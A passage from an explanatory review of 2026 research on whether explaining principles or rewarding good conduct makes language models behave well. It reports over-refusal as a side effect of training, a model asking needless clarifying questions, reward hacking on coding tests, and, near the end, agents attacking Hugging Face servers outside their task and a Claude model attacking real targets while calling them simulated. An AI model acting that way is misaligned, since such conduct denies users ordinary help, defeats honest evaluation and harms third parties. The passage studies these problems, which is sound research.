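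The effect was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. The charter model could still recite the charter in conversation and said it preferred following rules to making a profit, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

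Conflicting examples also weakened Li and colleagues' method, though less abruptly. When 2% of the example conversations violated the specification, the midtrained Qwen2.5's misconduct rate rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without midtraining. At 20%, the midtrained model misbehaved as often as the one without midtraining.

These results fit those of Ludan and colleagues, who planted shortcuts in the training data and found that written explanations helped only when the shortcut gave the right answer in nearly every training example. Explanations have the most influence when the examples don't determine which rule the model should learn.

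Principles should be most useful in situations that no example covers. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples and included them only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air applied those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing a clerk applying them.

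In a second test, models learned an invented version of Python. Examples of some rules made the models less likely to use the others, which they had only read about. GLM-4.5-Air's use of those other rules fell from 75% to 50% as the number of examples grew.

However, these experiments did not test whether giving reasons helps. The documents explained that the clerks wanted to apply the charter exactly, but hardly explained why its rules were good ones, and the rules of a programming language are largely arbitrary. A model is unlikely to work out a missing rule from the purpose of the others unless it has been told that purpose. The experiments show that describing a rule is a poor substitute for demonstrating it. Whether descriptions would come closer to matching demonstrations if they included a good reason is still unknown.

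### Attempts by other developers

Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted both of Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. They started with a list of desirable traits, had a larger Gemini model write conversations and documents that displayed them, and evaluated the trained model on four tests unlike the training conversations. In one test, the model plays a therapist, and another model plays a client who tries to get the therapist to confirm a delusion. Training on conversations improved results on all four tests, though only mildly on some, and midtraining improved results on most of the tests.

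The team spent many weeks on midtraining before it gave a positive result, and it often damaged the model's other abilities. Models could name the desired traits before they reliably acted on them. Like Anthropic, the team found that the stage where a model criticises and rewrites the text seemed to matter most. They suspect that documents work better when they explain how to weigh one trait against another, but they didn't test this separately.

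One of their early datasets was meant to teach the model to ask for clarification of unclear requests, using examples in which it did so. Each example was sensible, but there were so many that the model learned to ask without learning to do so only when a request was unclear. It began asking for clarification of questions like "What is 1+1?".

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. One model trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose a good action, including why they avoided the alternative. A second trained on documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to solve problems in mathematics, coding and similar subjects, with no further safety training.

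On multiple-choice questions like the scenarios in the training documents, the models ranked as expected, and the one trained on documents about good AIs scored highest. On more realistic chat tests, that model and the one trained on documents about bad AIs usually scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests with agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

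The second model serves as a control, much like the random highlights. If the reasons for good conduct had produced the gain on the chat tests, training on documents about bad conduct should not have produced an equal gain. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents simply made the subject more prominent to the model. This mechanism differs from regularisation, but under either one the gain does not come from the content of the explanation. Anthropic's more positive results may depend on the constitution documents, which discuss principles and show AIs following them, or on the later training in good conduct that OpenAI left out.

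*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) provides some evidence that the content of such documents can matter. Lowet and Kurzeja trained adapters, small sets of parameters added to an existing model, on synthetic text about a constitution. The adapters made models better at resisting attempts to talk them into misconduct, although the text contained no harmful requests. The benefit grew when they subtracted the effect of adapters trained on control text, which suggests that it did not come from the extra training alone. They did not compare text with and without reasons.

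### Rewarding good conduct instead of explaining it

A language model's conduct can also improve in new situations without written reasons in the training text. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI study that trained with scores alone. The team chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations for each trait in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering.

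In one conversation, a user wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots before an important visit, just to make their lights look brighter. A response scores well if it recommends a safer workaround, limits any update to a few robots that are charging, and states the remaining risk. These criteria contain much of what an explanation would, but the model learns only from the score the grader gives using them.

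These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data. The new model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests than a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. The gain was significant on 30 tests, and the loss was significant on three. On the 16 tests based on real use, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

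A stricter version used only conversations about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. One of these tests uses programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The model's score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

The team also ran a type of control that *Teaching Claude Why* lacks. They kept the conversations from all the fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. This produced no significant gains on any of 10 representative tests, while rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven. Practice on difficult conversations was therefore not enough, and the gains depended on what the grader rewarded.

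Part of the improvement comes from the new model's greater caution. It refused 23.9% of requests in the tests of conduct, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only questions that both models had answered. It is harder to judge how unfamiliar the tests were, because many of them measure honesty in some form and the training rewarded truthfulness, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. Their error margins account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

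The study and Anthropic's results together make it hard to argue that a model must read reasons to behave well in new situations. Reasons could still make training more efficient or reliable. To find out, researchers would have to give two models the same rewards and examples but teach only one why the rewarded conduct is right.

### Conduct outside the tests

Nearly all of these results come from simulations, and conduct in real systems can differ. Khursheed and colleagues mention two incidents from 2026 in which models broke rules they knew. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face, although they had noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task. In the other, a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that the targets were simulated.

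Khursheed and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning that rewards rule-breaking could be one factor, but their experiments do not establish what caused either incident. We also can't tell from the incidents whether explaining principles helps, because nobody knows how the same models would have acted without that part of their training. The incidents show that a model can identify a rule and still circumvent it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encouraged this.
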